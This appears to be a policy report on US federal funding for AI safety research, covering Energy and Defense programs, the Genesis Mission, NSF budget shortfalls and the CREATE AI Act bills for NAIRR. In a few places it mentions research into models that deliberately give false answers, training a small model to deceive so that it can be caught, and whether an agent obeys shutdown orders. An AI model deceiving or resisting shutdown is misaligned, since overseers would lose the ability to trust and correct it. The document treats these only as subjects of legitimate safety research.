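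The safety proposal most relevant to the department was the roadmap's request for test beds and model evaluation tools at NNSA. The agency has the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model is giving useful help to someone building a nuclear weapon. But its AI budget also pays for other work, and NITRD does not list model evaluation separately. For FY2026, the administration proposed $82 million for NNSA's AI research, slightly less than the year before, and a 20 percent cut for the rest of the department.

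In July 2024 Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the Department of Energy AI Act, which would have authorized a large AI program at the department. The bill did not become law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

Buntz (2026) reported in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* that the latest White House request, for FY2027, included $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers and a 10 percent cut to nondefense research overall. Safety researchers could use the supercomputers if they got time on them, but so could researchers in other fields, such as battery design.

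### Defense research on reliable AI

The military has its own reasons to want reliable AI, since a targeting system that an enemy can fool can do more harm than good. DARPA's GARD program studied how to protect machine-learning systems from inputs meant to fool them. Mowshowitz described the DARPA work in the roadmap as a mix of military applications and safety research, including interpretability.

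Most of this money continues defense AI research that Congress was already funding before 2023. DARPA's core AI research received $322 million in FY2024 and an estimated $324 million in FY2025, and the administration proposed cutting it to $242 million for FY2026. The rest of the Defense Department reported $483 million in FY2024 and $531 million in FY2025. That increase depended on $100 million of supplemental funding, which NITRD does not link to any safety program. NITRD also gives no separate figure for reliability.

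The reliability work mostly falls under trustworthy-AI research. Protecting an image classifier from doctored photographs does not show whether a capable agent will obey a shutdown order. Some methods, such as interpretability, can help with both problems. A fair estimate of defense spending on alignment and control would therefore be above zero, but the published totals do not allow a more precise one.

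Whether the commission's defense target was met depends on what counts as AI research. NITRD counted $855 million for FY2025, about a tenth of the $8 billion the commissioners wanted. But *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget*, by GovWin IQ, a firm that tracks government contracts, found that the Defense Department had requested $20.9 billion for AI-related programs that year, more than twice the target. That total includes weapons development and procurement, so it is a poor measure of research on AI itself.

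### The Genesis Mission

The most recent large figure is $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025. An executive order cannot appropriate money, and the mission had no defined budget at the time.

On July 22, 2026, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) described the $5 billion as federal "commitments" from more than 15 agencies, but did not give an amount for each agency or say which years the money would come from. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told the House Science Committee that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. He also said that total federal research funding would fall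 in 2027. By his account, most of the $5 billion comes from existing agency budgets and is being directed by the administration toward AI for science.

AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) identified some of the parts:

- The Energy Department committed more than $250 million from its budget to research awards.
- The Defense Department said it was on track to commit over $200 million from FY2026 and over $1.3 billion from FY2027.
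- NASA's administrator estimated that his agency would contribute over $100 million over the next few years.

These add up to about $1.85 billion, little more than a third of the announced $5 billion. The largest part depends on FY2027 money, and Congress had not passed any regular FY2027 appropriations bill when the Defense Department made its commitment. The remaining $3 billion or so has no public breakdown that could be compared with an appropriations act. The announcement doesn't show that Congress appropriated the full amount for this purpose.

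The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) separately announced more than $800 million in commitments to the program from outside partners. Some of that may not be cash. Google's share, for example, is $40 million in AI use and cloud computing credits.

None of the 18 challenges in the White House announcement is AI safety research. They include finding the causes of chronic disease, improving the electric grid, designing new materials and tracing nuclear material to its source. One is to detect biological threats early, which could limit the damage if someone used AI to make a pathogen but would not make the AI itself safer. Another would use AI agents to speed up the design and certification of nuclear weapon components, an application that badly needs reliable AI.

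The first research awards have the same focus. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Energy Department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. The largest award is $60 million over three years, about a fifth of the money for all 278. It pays for the Prometheus project at Idaho National Laboratory, which aims to halve the time needed to develop a nuclear reactor, according to *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (Nuclear News, 2026). Its scientists will presumably have to check their models' predictions, which is a form of reliability research, but its purpose is to build a better reactor.

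The awards also show that the administration could quickly organize a research competition on a subject it cared about. The Energy Department opened applications in March 2026 and announced the winners four months later, with 142 universities taking part. A competition for alignment and control research could have used the same process.

### Whether the general target absorbed the safety request

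One explanation for the lack of safety money is that senators made safety part of the $32 billion target. On this view, they heard scientists ask for safety research, put it on a long list of AI spending, and could then say they had supported it without setting aside any money for it.

A reader of the roadmap could reasonably conclude that the $32 billion would support safety. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, who all wanted technical safety research, took part in the forums, and the senators responded with a few trustworthy-AI topics and one line about the Safety Institute. But the total came from a commission mainly concerned with competition with China, and the senators did not raise it to cover what the scientists had asked for. Congress could have met the target by spending the whole amount on chips and medical research.

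But it doesn't explain where the money went. Congress did not provide the $32 billion, so there was no large new fund from which safety research could have received too small a share. In FY2025, non-defense AI research received only about a fifth of the commission's planned amount. If senators had reserved 1 percent of the target for alignment and control research, that would have meant $320 million a year on paper, but 1 percent of what non-defense agencies reported for FY2025 would have been about $33 million.

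The claim also assumes there was a separate safety budget for the target to replace. The academics had not proposed a sum, and no appropriations proposal for their program is known to have been dropped in favor of the roadmap. The senators could have reserved a share for safety and chose not to, but the emergency appropriation never passed, so a reserved share would not have paid for any research.

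## National Science Foundation budgets, authorized and appropriated

NSF was the natural agency to meet the academics' requests because it already funded university computer science and ran the safety program that Russell wanted Congress to enlarge. When he testified in July 2023, two laws also authorized large increases in NSF's budget. Congress did not fund most of those increases, and NSF received slightly less for FY2026 than for FY2022, even before adjusting for inflation.

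### The two authorizing laws

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress passed as part of a defense policy bill, set yearly ceilings for AI research and education at NSF: $868 million for FY2021, $911 million for FY2022, $957 million for FY2023, $1,005 million for FY2024 and $1,055 million for FY2025, totaling about $4.8 billion. The act named trustworthy AI among the subjects NSF should support but reserved none of the money for it.

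The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set ceilings on NSF's total budget that rise from $11.9 billion for FY2023 to $18.9 billion for FY2027, or about $81 billion over the five years. The FY2027 ceiling is more than twice the $8.8 billion NSF had in FY2022. The Congressional Research Service lists the programs for which the act names separate amounts, and none is for AI research. The closest covers fellowships and traineeships in a group of technology fields that includes AI, with a ceiling of $350 million for FY2023 and $1 billion for FY2027.

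The two sets of ceilings cannot be added together, because NSF's AI money is part of its total budget. The AI schedule ended with FY2025, and the CHIPS schedule ends with FY2027, the current fiscal year.

The CHIPS and Science Act appropriated money directly for the semiconductor industry, so companies did not have to wait for a yearly spending bill. But the act authorized funding for NSF and appropriated almost none, as Joel Widder, a longtime advocate for the agency, points out in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026). The exception is a fund for training semiconductor workers, from which NSF lists $50 million for each of FY2025, FY2026 and FY2027.

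### The shortfall

NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) gives the President's requests and the enacted amounts since FY2008. The table compares them, in billions of dollars, with the CHIPS ceilings and the amounts each chamber's appropriators proposed.

| Fiscal year | Authorized | President's request | House bill | Senate bill | Enacted | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.90 | 10.49 | 9.6 | 10.3 | 9.88 | 2.02 |
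| 2024 | 15.65 | 11.35 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 9.06 | 6.59 |
| 2025 | 16.71 | 10.18 | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.83 | 7.88 |
| 2026 | 17.83 | 3.90 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 8.75 | 9.08 |
| 2027 | 18.92 | 3.96 | 7.0 | 8.8 | Pending | Pending |

The shortfall is the authorized amount minus the enacted amount. For FY2026:

$17,832 million − $8,750 million = $9,082 million

NSF therefore received 49 percent of what the law authorized that year. The four completed years add up as follows:

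$2.02 billion + $6.59 billion + $7.88 billion + $9.08 billion = $25.57 billion

The cumulative shortfall ranges from $25.3 billion to $26.6 billion, depending on whether two items count as enacted. The FY2023 figure used here includes about $1.04 billion of supplemental money, which the Congressional Research Service leaves out of its main series. The FY2025 figure excludes the $234 million for research facilities that the President canceled.

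Most of the $36.5 billion that Congress provided over those four years only maintained NSF's FY2022 budget, which would have totaled $35.4 billion if repeated each year. The act authorized $26.7 billion more than that, of which Congress provided about $1.2 billion, or 4 percent. Nearly all of that increase came in FY2023.

Congress has often authorized more for NSF than it later appropriated. A 2002 law authorized $9.8 billion for the agency for FY2007, but Congress provided $5.9 billion, or 60 percent. The Congressional Research Service's history lists dollar ceilings for NSF back to FY1969, and FY2026 is the first year in which Congress provided less than half the authorized amount.

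Appropriators are only partly responsible for the gap. The Biden administration also requested less than the authorized amount every year, including only 61 percent of it for FY2025. Universities have scaled back their requests too. The Association of American Universities asked for $9.9 billion for FY2027, a little over half the authorized amount (AAU 2026).

For FY2024, Congress gave NSF less than either chamber's bill had proposed. Congress had agreed in 2023 to cap total spending, and NSF's budget fell by 8 percent in the first year after Bengio and Russell testified.

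### The budget after inflation

In FY2023 dollars, as calculated by the Congressional Research Service, NSF's regular budget peaked at $9.5 billion in FY2020 and had fallen to $8.6 billion by FY2025. By the service's inflation factor for FY2026, that year's $8.75 billion is worth about $8.2 billion. That is 14 percent below the peak and almost exactly what NSF had in FY2006, as Widder also found.

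These figures leave out supplemental money. With the supplement, NSF had $9.9 billion in FY2023, the first year of the CHIPS schedule. After inflation, its budget had fallen 17 percent by FY2026, while the authorized amount had grown 40 percent.

### How NSF divided its FY2026 money

In its first budget of the current term, the administration requested $3.9 billion for the NSF for FY2026. The Senate committee approved $9.0 billion in July 2025, and the House committee approved $7.0 billion in September. Congress provided $8.75 billion in the final law in January 2026.

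The law gave NSF's main research account $7,176.5 million, the same amount it received in FY2024, but the agency divided the money differently. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, compared NSF's current spending plan with its FY2024 plan and found that funding for the Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP), which helps turn research into products, grew from $618 million to $901 million. The six older research directorates together lost $860 million, or 16 percent. Funding fell by 40 percent for the social sciences, 27 percent for biology and 17 percent for engineering.

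According to Widder, Congress's final spending agreement called for no directorate to fall more than 5 percent below its FY2024 level, but all six older directorates have now fallen further than that. They include the computing directorate, which funds most of NSF's core computer science. Only about a third of the money the six directorates lost went to TIP, and most of the rest went to programs that span several fields, support services and polar research.

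TIP's new X-Labs program will pay teams $10 million to $50 million a year under milestone-based contracts, outside the rules for ordinary NSF grants. In June, *Science* reported cuts of at least 20 to 30 percent across hundreds of NSF's core programs, and its sources inside the agency suspected that the money was going to X-Labs. Widder says NSF has not explained the cuts. By late June, NSF had made roughly half as many awards as at the same point in 2025.

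A professor proposing an AI control project would usually apply to one of the core programs. The budget for those programs shrank in FY2026, even though Congress had kept the research account level.

### The FY2027 negotiations

On April 3, 2026, the administration asked for $3.96 billion for NSF for FY2027, a cut of about 55 percent. NSF also gives a total of $4.86 billion, which includes $900 million from outside the yearly appropriations for an Antarctic research ship. The request would close the social sciences directorate and cut the engineering directorate by 75 percent from its FY2025 level. Widder reports that NSF would fund 7 percent of grant applications, down from 19 percent.

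The House Appropriations Committee approved $7.0 billion for NSF on May 13 by a vote of 32 to 28, according to O'Toole's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Spending Bill With NSF Cut*. That is 20 percent less than NSF's current funding. COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026) lists a cut of only 10.3 percent for the research account, but the House bill would also fund STEM education from that account. STEM education now has its own account, and the House amount is 21 percent less than the two current accounts combined.

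Six months later, on November 12, the Senate Appropriations Committee published five draft bills, ending what McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, called a long delay. The committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $8.8 billion for NSF. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an advocacy group's analysis, gives a more precise figure of about $8.83 billion. That would be an increase of $80 million, or 0.9 percent, less than expected inflation.

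The Senate text is a draft, labeled on its first page as being for the committee's use "in preparation for markup", the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it. The draft would keep STEM education as a separate account. The accompanying report rejects the closing of the social sciences directorate and criticizes the administration for ignoring earlier limits on cuts to directorates. The House bill does not address the closing, according to COSSA.

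The House and Senate figures for NSF in FY2027 are about $1.8 billion apart. They were $2 billion apart for FY2026, and the final law set funding seven-eighths of the way from the House figure to the Senate's. The same split would give NSF about $8.6 billion for FY2027. This is only a rough guide, since Congress may settle on a different split.

Stand Up for Science Foundation wrote on November 19 that negotiators had settled neither the amounts nor the protective language. NSF also faces strong competition for funding. The administration asked Congress on November 12 for $30.1 billion to modernize air traffic control and raised the request to $50.1 billion within a week, after a nationwide ground stop. It wants a large increase for defense as well.

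The University of Washington reported that appropriators hoped to finish the FY2027 bills before the continuing resolution expires on December 11. It also noted that some Democrats could have a reason to wait, because their party will control Congress next year. With less than a week left, no final FY2027 amount for NSF has been announced.

Another continuing resolution would probably keep NSF near its current rate of $8.75 billion a year. That is within 1 percent of the Senate figure and far above the House figure, so the agency's supporters have little total funding to lose from a delay. A delay would do more harm to new programs, which generally cannot start under a continuing resolution.

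Much will also depend on who runs NSF when the money arrives. AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026) reported that the agency's leadership was in doubt. The White House fired every member of NSF's governing board in April, and the seats were still empty in September.

### AI spending within the total

NSF tallies AI spending across its directorates, so a biology grant that develops AI tools can count toward the total. The agency's FY2024 plan put about $636 million into AI, which was 7 percent of its budget and 63 percent of the $1,005 million that the National AI Initiative Act had authorized. The shortfall was $369 million. NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* listed the FY2025 amount as still to be determined. If AI spending stayed level that year, the shortfall grew to about $420 million.

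The administration clearly tried to protect AI in its budget requests. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reported that it wanted to keep AI and quantum funding level while cutting NSF by more than half. NSF's detailed request for FY2026 included $655.2 million for AI, 3 percent more than in the FY2024 plan. The Congressional Research Service compared it with the amounts for other technologies:

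| Field | FY2026 request, in millions | Change from FY2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | $655.2 | +3.1% |
| Quantum information science | $231.2 | +0.4% |
| Biotechnology | $248.6 | −29.7% |
| Microelectronics and semiconductors | $65.8 | −53.9% |
| Advanced wireless | $59.5 | −58.5% |
| Advanced manufacturing | $110.1 | −64.6% |

NSF funding for everything except AI would have fallen by about 61 percent, and AI's share of the agency's budget would have risen from 7 percent to 17 percent. For FY2027, the administration again asked for $655.23 million for AI, which is about 3 percent less than in FY2024 after inflation.

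The protection was also weaker than the AI total suggests. The FY2027 request would cut the computing directorate to $346 million, 63 percent less than in FY2025. The AI total is nearly twice that amount, so at least $309 million would have to come from other parts of NSF, most of which would also face deep cuts. Those parts could reach the target by moving money from other subjects into AI or, to some extent, by counting more of their existing projects as AI. In either case, a computer scientist who works on the mathematics behind AI safety might have less money available.

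Congress rejected the FY2026 request, so these figures don't show what NSF spent on AI that year. The Senate committee had asked the agency to spend at least as much on AI as in FY2024, while the House committee expressed support without naming an amount. NSF's FY2027 request compares its plans mainly with FY2025, and its overview gives no FY2026 amount for AI. The administration clearly shielded AI from the cuts it proposed, but AI researchers may not have been shielded from the cuts NSF made, since the computing directorate ended up more than 5 percent below its FY2024 level.

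### Why a larger budget might not reach safety research

NSF's *AI Impacts* fact sheet estimates that the agency provides roughly a quarter of federal support for AI research at American colleges and universities. But NSF's AI total does not show how much of the work concerns safety. The overview of the FY2027 request says the money will support research, education, computing, data and test beds, to build better AI systems and use them for science and economic growth. It does not mention safety as a purpose. The fact sheet also counts more than $200 million in 2025 funding for about 400 AI startups.

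A larger NSF budget does not guarantee a large increase for computing. NSF's one large increase of the period came in FY2023, when it received about $1 billion more than the year before. According to Widder, the agency put about half of the increase into TIP, and the computing directorate was among those that grew by only a few percent over two years. NSF might have divided the money the same way if Congress had funded the full CHIPS schedule.

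If Congress had appropriated the full $17.8 billion for FY2026 and AI had kept its 7 percent share, NSF would have had about $1.25 billion for AI, roughly twice its FY2024 amount. The act would not have reserved any of the increase for safety.

The committees' instructions would not have changed that. For FY2026 the Senate committee expressed support for research on the "transparency, interpretability, and explainability of AI", which covers part of trustworthy-AI research and some work useful for control, but it did not specify an amount. For FY2027 the House committee told NSF to prioritize research that serves national security, including AI and quantum computing. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* introduces AI research as a way "to enhance American competitiveness".

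NSF could pay for more safety research without a larger budget. A $50 million program for alignment and control research would take less than 0.6 percent of its FY2026 appropriation. The budget of its Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP) grew by $283 million between FY2024 and FY2026, while the research account stayed the same.

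## The National AI Research Resource and the CREATE AI Act

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers computing power, data and software instead of money. When Fei-Fei Li asked the Senate for it in September 2023, a federal task force had already designed it, and members of both chambers had introduced the CREATE AI Act to make it permanent. NSF has run a pilot since January 2024, and Congress gave the pilot $30 million for FY2026. The bill has still not become law. An earlier version would have reserved some of the computing for work on safety and related subjects, but neither of the texts members put forward in 2026 would.

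### What NAIRR supplies

Suppose a university group wants to know whether the activity inside a language model reveals when the model is deliberately giving a false answer. A commercial chatbot returns only text, so the group has to download a model and run it on chips where researchers can record that activity. A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, takes up about 140 gigabytes at a common level of precision. That is several times what a desktop graphics card can hold, and the group will want to repeat the experiment on other models.

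NAIRR connects such a group with an institution that has the chips. The pilot draws on machines and services that supercomputing centers, federal agencies and companies already run. A researcher applies with a short proposal describing the project and the type and amount of resources it needs. If the proposal passes review, the researcher gets an allocation, such as hours on a particular supercomputer or credit with a cloud company. An allocation can't pay a graduate student's salary, so most safety researchers would need an ordinary grant as well.

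Academics wanted NAIRR mainly because companies had so much more computing than they did. *CREATE AI Act of 2023*, a fact sheet from the office of Senator Heinrich, one of the bill's sponsors, contrasted the tens of billions of dollars that companies like Google and Meta invest each year with a public service that would be free or cheap to use. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs a center for responsible AI at New York University, later told the House Science Committee that "we simply cannot compete against China" without NAIRR, according to NYU's *NAIRR 'Essential' to maintain US leadership in AI, experts say*.

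Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and the bill's main House sponsor, has a concern closer to safety. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) quotes him as worried that advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies". Outside scientists would then have trouble checking what the companies reported about their own systems. NAIRR only partly solves this problem, because computing time does not give researchers access to the internals of models that companies keep private.

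### The task force's plan

Congress authorized the task force in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Its final report, published on January 24, 2023, proposed that a steering committee of federal agencies set the direction, an office at NSF manage the program, and an independent organization run it from day to day. That organization would own little of the computing. Agencies would pay various providers for it, and researchers would reach all the providers through one website.

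The task force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over the first six years. Most of that, $2.25 billion, would buy computing, data and other resources in three rounds of $750 million, one every two years. The operating organization would need another $55 million to $65 million a year. The estimate predates the post-ChatGPT race to build large language models, so an equally ambitious plan would probably cost more today.

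Advancing trustworthy AI was one of the plan's four goals. The others were to spur innovation, bring a wider range of people into the field and increase the country's capacity for AI research.

### The pilot

President Biden ordered the pilot in October 2023, in the executive order that also set much of his administration's AI safety policy, and NSF launched the pilot three months later. The Texas Advanced Computing Center's *NSF Selects TACC Supercomputers for National AI Research Resource Pilot* (2024) reported that the center's Frontera and Lonestar6 were among six national supercomputers in the program. Axios (2024) reported that the pilot was planned to last two years.

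Companies supplied much of the rest. Nvidia pledged $30 million in technology over two years, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. NSF now counts more than 25 partners in the pilot from outside government, including nonprofits.

But this arrangement weakens the argument Amodei made for NAIRR in 2023, that it could fund research on measuring AI systems that would not depend on a company. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) names OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies that the pilot connected with researchers, so a professor who studies the flaws in an OpenAI model might do so with OpenAI's help. There is no sign that a partner has used this position to discourage criticism. Still, a public program with its own budget could buy what researchers asked for instead of relying on what companies decide to give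 each year.

Demand for the pilot grew quickly. It had made more than 150 awards by the time Stoyanovich testified and had supported more than 800 research projects by September 2026. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the total at about 900 research teams and educators, in all 50 states, over two and a half years, or about 360 a year.

### How many projects concern safety

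AI safety was among the subjects of the first 35 projects, which NSF and the Energy Department announced in May 2024. NSF's later total of more than 800 projects is not broken down by subject, so it doesn't show how many meet either definition of safety research.

NAIRR's stated aims have also shifted. In 2023, Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored the first bill, said that NAIRR would "democratize AI safety research", according to Senator Booker's office. The program now has four official goals, which Bruch lists as speeding up discovery, training workers, increasing the use of public and private resources, and advancing "AI interpretability, security and trust". The experiment on false answers would fit the last goal well because it is interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. A project on new materials would fit the first goal equally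 well, and NSF has not said how it divides the computing among the four.

### What Congress has provided

For FY2026, the House committee recommended $25 million for the pilot and the Senate committee recommended $30 million. The final agreement provided $30 million. The task force's plan works out to much more per year:

$2.6 billion ÷ 6 years = $433 million a year

$30 million ÷ $433 million = 6.9 percent

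At $30 million a year, Congress would take almost 87 years to spend what the task force wanted to spend in six. This comparison somewhat understates the pilot's resources because it leaves out donated cloud credits and supercomputer time that agencies pay for separately. If those were worth another $70 million a year, which is only a guess, NAIRR would be running at 23 percent of the planned level.

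Congress has not settled an amount for FY2027. The continuing resolution's ban on new activities should not affect the pilot, which was funded in FY2026, so NSF can keep spending on it at about the same rate. The final amount will depend partly on NSF's total budget, which the House bill would cut by a fifth. A proportional cut would leave NAIRR with $24 million, though appropriators often protect AI programs when they cut others.

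### What $30 million buys

Bengio put the cost of training a large model at $100 million. NAIRR's whole FY2026 appropriation would pay for less than a third of one such training run. Clark cited pre-2020 prices of no more than $100,000 for a large system, and at those prices the same appropriation would have paid for at least 300 training runs.

Most academic projects don't train a large model from scratch, so it also helps to look at what each team could get. Suppose that an hour on one advanced AI chip costs $3 and that NSF spent the entire $30 million on computing:

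$30 million ÷ $3 = 10 million chip-hours

That would keep about 1,140 chips running for a year. If 360 teams shared the time equally, each would get roughly 28,000 chip-hours, enough to run an eight-chip server continuously for nearly five months. At $6 an hour, each team would get half as much.

A safety group with five months on such a server could, for example, study the internals of models that anyone can download, or retrain a small model to behave deceptively and then test ways of catching it. It could not train a frontier model or reproduce experiments that need one, which rules out anything like the frontier laboratories that Bengio proposed in December 2023. The real share would be smaller, because some of the money has to pay for staff, training and user support.

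### The first CREATE AI Act

Young and Senators Martin Heinrich, Cory Booker and Mike Rounds introduced the first version in July 2023, the same month as the hearing with Bengio and Russell, and House members introduced a matching bill. The *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023) opened with findings that few organizations can afford the computing and data that AI research needs. According to BillTrack50's summary, the rest of the bill would create an office to manage the program, allow for advisory committees, set rules on eligibility, privacy, security and fees, and list what NAIRR must provide.

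The Senate committee approved the bill on July 31, 2024, and the House Science Committee approved its version by voice vote on September 11, according to LegiScan's *US SB2714* (2024). The Senate bill went onto the calendar of measures awaiting a floor vote on December 17, with less than three weeks left in that Congress. The Senate never held that vote, and both bills expired.

### The 2025 House bill

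Obernolte and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *CREATE AI Act of 2025* in the House on March 26, 2025. It is the most detailed of the recent versions and would do the most for safety research.

The bill closely followed the task force's design for governing NAIRR. NSF would have one year to establish NAIRR and would set up an office with at least three full-time employees. A steering group of agencies, chaired by the President's science adviser, would approve the operating plan, review the budget and evaluate the program every year. NSF's office would choose an outside organization to run NAIRR.

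Under the CREATE AI Act, researchers, teachers and students could use NAIRR if they were based in the United States and belonged to a university, nonprofit, federal agency or federally funded research center. Russell's group at Berkeley could therefore apply, but Bengio's in Montreal could not. Small companies would qualify if they had received federal research funding or other agency money, but large companies would not. The bill also excluded anyone who worked for, or was authorized to act for, certain foreign governments, including China's.

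The CREATE AI Act would require NAIRR to offer at least computing, data, educational tools and testbeds. The computing would include "structured access" to AI models through a programming interface, which lets a researcher send a model thousands of test questions automatically. The bill made all four resources subject to available appropriations, so NSF could lawfully offer less if Congress did not fund them fully.

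A testbed is a controlled setting where researchers can measure how well a system performs or how it fails. NSF's contractor would work with NIST to arrange access to testbeds and would publish a catalog of those open to researchers. Anyone developing tests for dangerous behavior could have used this provision, though the bill did not require any testbed to cover such behavior.

**Safety.** The bill would affect safety research mainly through three rules on who gets computing time. When deciding on access, the operator would have to:

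- consider how far a project relates to privacy, ethics, safety, security, risk mitigation or trustworthiness
- give projects focused on these topics "a significant percentage" of each year's computing
- consider such projects first when researchers asked for more computing than NAIRR had

This provision comes closer than any other, in any version, to reserving a budget for safety research. If NAIRR had $30 million worth of computing a year and the operator read "significant" as 20 percent, these projects would get $6 million worth. At the task force's level of funding, the same share would be about $87 million a year.

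However, the operator could satisfy the rule without supporting any project on alignment or control, because the list of topics ends with any others that show a project to be "in the public interest". A study that uses AI to predict wildfires or find tumors would meet that test. The bill also did not define "significant".

The bill also required reviews of applications to use NAIRR and audits of research done with it, to check for problems with safety, security, privacy and ethics. These rules would make that research safer but would not increase the amount of research on AI safety.

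Under the bill, NAIRR could accept cash, services and property from private donors. It could also charge fees, as long as it kept a free tier and research remained its main purpose. The bill did not authorize any sum, so it gave appropriators neither a ceiling nor a target for NAIRR's budget.

### The 2026 texts

The same four senators introduced the Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), S. 4441, on April 29, 2026. It is much shorter and drops the steering group. An office inside NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which supports computing facilities for researchers, would run the program. The purposes are now to advance AI research and research that uses AI, and to train workers. The bill does not reserve a share of computing, give priority to safety projects or require safety reviews, although three of its sponsors, Young, Heinrich and Rounds, helped write the 2024 roadmap that called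 for work on trustworthy AI.

Obernolte offered a new text of the House bill at a committee meeting on June 25, 2026. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) replaces the entire 2025 version. Its most important change is that NSF must establish NAIRR only if its director "determines" that the pilot "is successful". The text does not define success or set a deadline for deciding, so a director who didn't want the program could block it by never making that determination. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that created the pilot, but the text still identifies the pilot by that order.

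The House text keeps a little more on safety than the Senate bill. NSF would review NAIRR's resources for concerns about safety, security, privacy and ethics, and the operator would train new users on these issues. The text refers to its section on policies and governance for the details of the review, but that section covers only eligibility, open-source software, fees and research security. The House text drops both the reserved share of computing and the priority for safety projects.

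| | 2025 House bill | S. 4441 (April 2026) | House substitute (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must NSF create NAIRR? | Yes, within a year | Yes, within a year | Only if the director finds the pilot successful |
| Who runs it | NSF office, steering group and outside operator | NSF office, which may delegate tasks | NSF director, who may choose an outside operator |
| Computing reserved for safety and related topics | "A significant percentage" | None | None |
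| Safety checks | Review of applications and audits of research | None | Review of resources and training for users |
| Testbeds | Access arranged with NIST, plus a catalog | Listed as a resource | Listed as a resource |
| Private contributions | Cash, services and property | Services and other in-kind gifts | Services and other in-kind gifts |
| Sum authorized | None | None | None |

Some smaller changes could matter to particular users. S. 4441 would encourage researchers to release software they develop on NAIRR as open source. That suits most science, but a team that built a tool for getting dangerous answers out of a chatbot might have good reason to keep it private. The House text would bar any institution that operates in a "foreign country of concern", which includes China. New York University, where Stoyanovich teaches, has an affiliated campus in Shanghai, so its eligibility could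 depend on how "operates" is defined.

The House Science Committee adopted the new text by voice vote, along with an amendment from Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, to make NAIRR's resources work with one another. It then approved the bill 29 to 0, according to the committee. Obernolte told his colleagues that NAIRR would give researchers what they need "to develop safe and trustworthy AI", though his text no longer included the rules that favored such work.

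### Where the bill stands

The House bill has 35 sponsors, 26 of them Democrats. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB2385* listed no action after the committee vote. S. 4441 went to the Senate Commerce Committee when it was introduced and has had no known vote. Both bills will expire unless they become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

Bipartisan support has not yet been enough to pass the bill. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents university computer science departments and other computing research organizations, predicted in 2025 that the bill would have to join a larger package to advance. One possible package is the draft Great American AI Act, whose section 423 covers NAIRR. That would tie a proposal with almost no declared opponents to much more disputed ones. Roll Call reported that the framework Obernolte is drafting with Democrat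 Lori Trahan would also override many state AI laws.

NAIRR has continued without the bill. NSF already had the authority to run the pilot, and Congress has shown that it will fund the work. A law would mainly make NAIRR harder to abandon. The House text would have less of this effect than the other texts because it leaves the decision to the NSF director.

### The unfunded-mandate objection

Computer scientists would benefit most from NAIRR, yet they have doubts about the bill that would create it. CRA's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) warned that if Congress ordered NSF to run the program without funding it, NSF "would be obligated to reallocate its budget". It added that private donations were unlikely to make up the difference, and questioned whether running NAIRR without federal support would be prudent at a time of expected cuts.

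The sponsors answered that NAIRR could succeed "without requiring a massive new federal expenditure". Partners would contribute cloud computing, data, storage, models and teaching tools, and the program would make better use of existing machines.

The pilot gives them some support. It reached hundreds of research teams while Congress provided a small fraction of what the task force had requested. But donated cloud credits do not pay the people who review applications, keep the website running and help a biologist use a supercomputer for the first time. Those jobs require cash, which NSF has provided so far.

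How much NSF would have to reallocate depends on the bill, but none of the three texts would force it to build the task force's $433 million version of NAIRR. The 2025 bill required NSF to set up an office and choose an operator, but it promised computing only as far as appropriations allowed, so NSF could have complied for a few million dollars a year. S. 4441 also requires a program within a year, but it lets NSF limit free access to what available funds will cover. Under the House substitute, a director who could not afford NAIRR could decline to declare the pilot a success.

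The pressure to expand NAIRR supports CRA's worry better than the text of the law does. Once the program is permanent, researchers and members of Congress will expect it to grow, and NSF's main research account is flexible enough to fund that growth with money that would otherwise go to grants. The $30 million for FY2026 is 0.3 percent of NSF's budget, but the full plan would take about 5 percent. Its $433 million a year is more than the $346 million the administration requested for the entire computing directorate for FY2027.

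Trading grants for computing time could hurt safety research. A professor who gains computing time but loses the grant that pays two doctoral students may do less research, while a group that already has students and money for salaries but no chips may do more. No version of the bill specifies how NSF should balance the two.

### The operations center

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Kelley. To prepare a successor, NSF published a call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), on September 2, 2025, with applications due in February 2026. NSF described the call as the first step from a pilot to a lasting national program.

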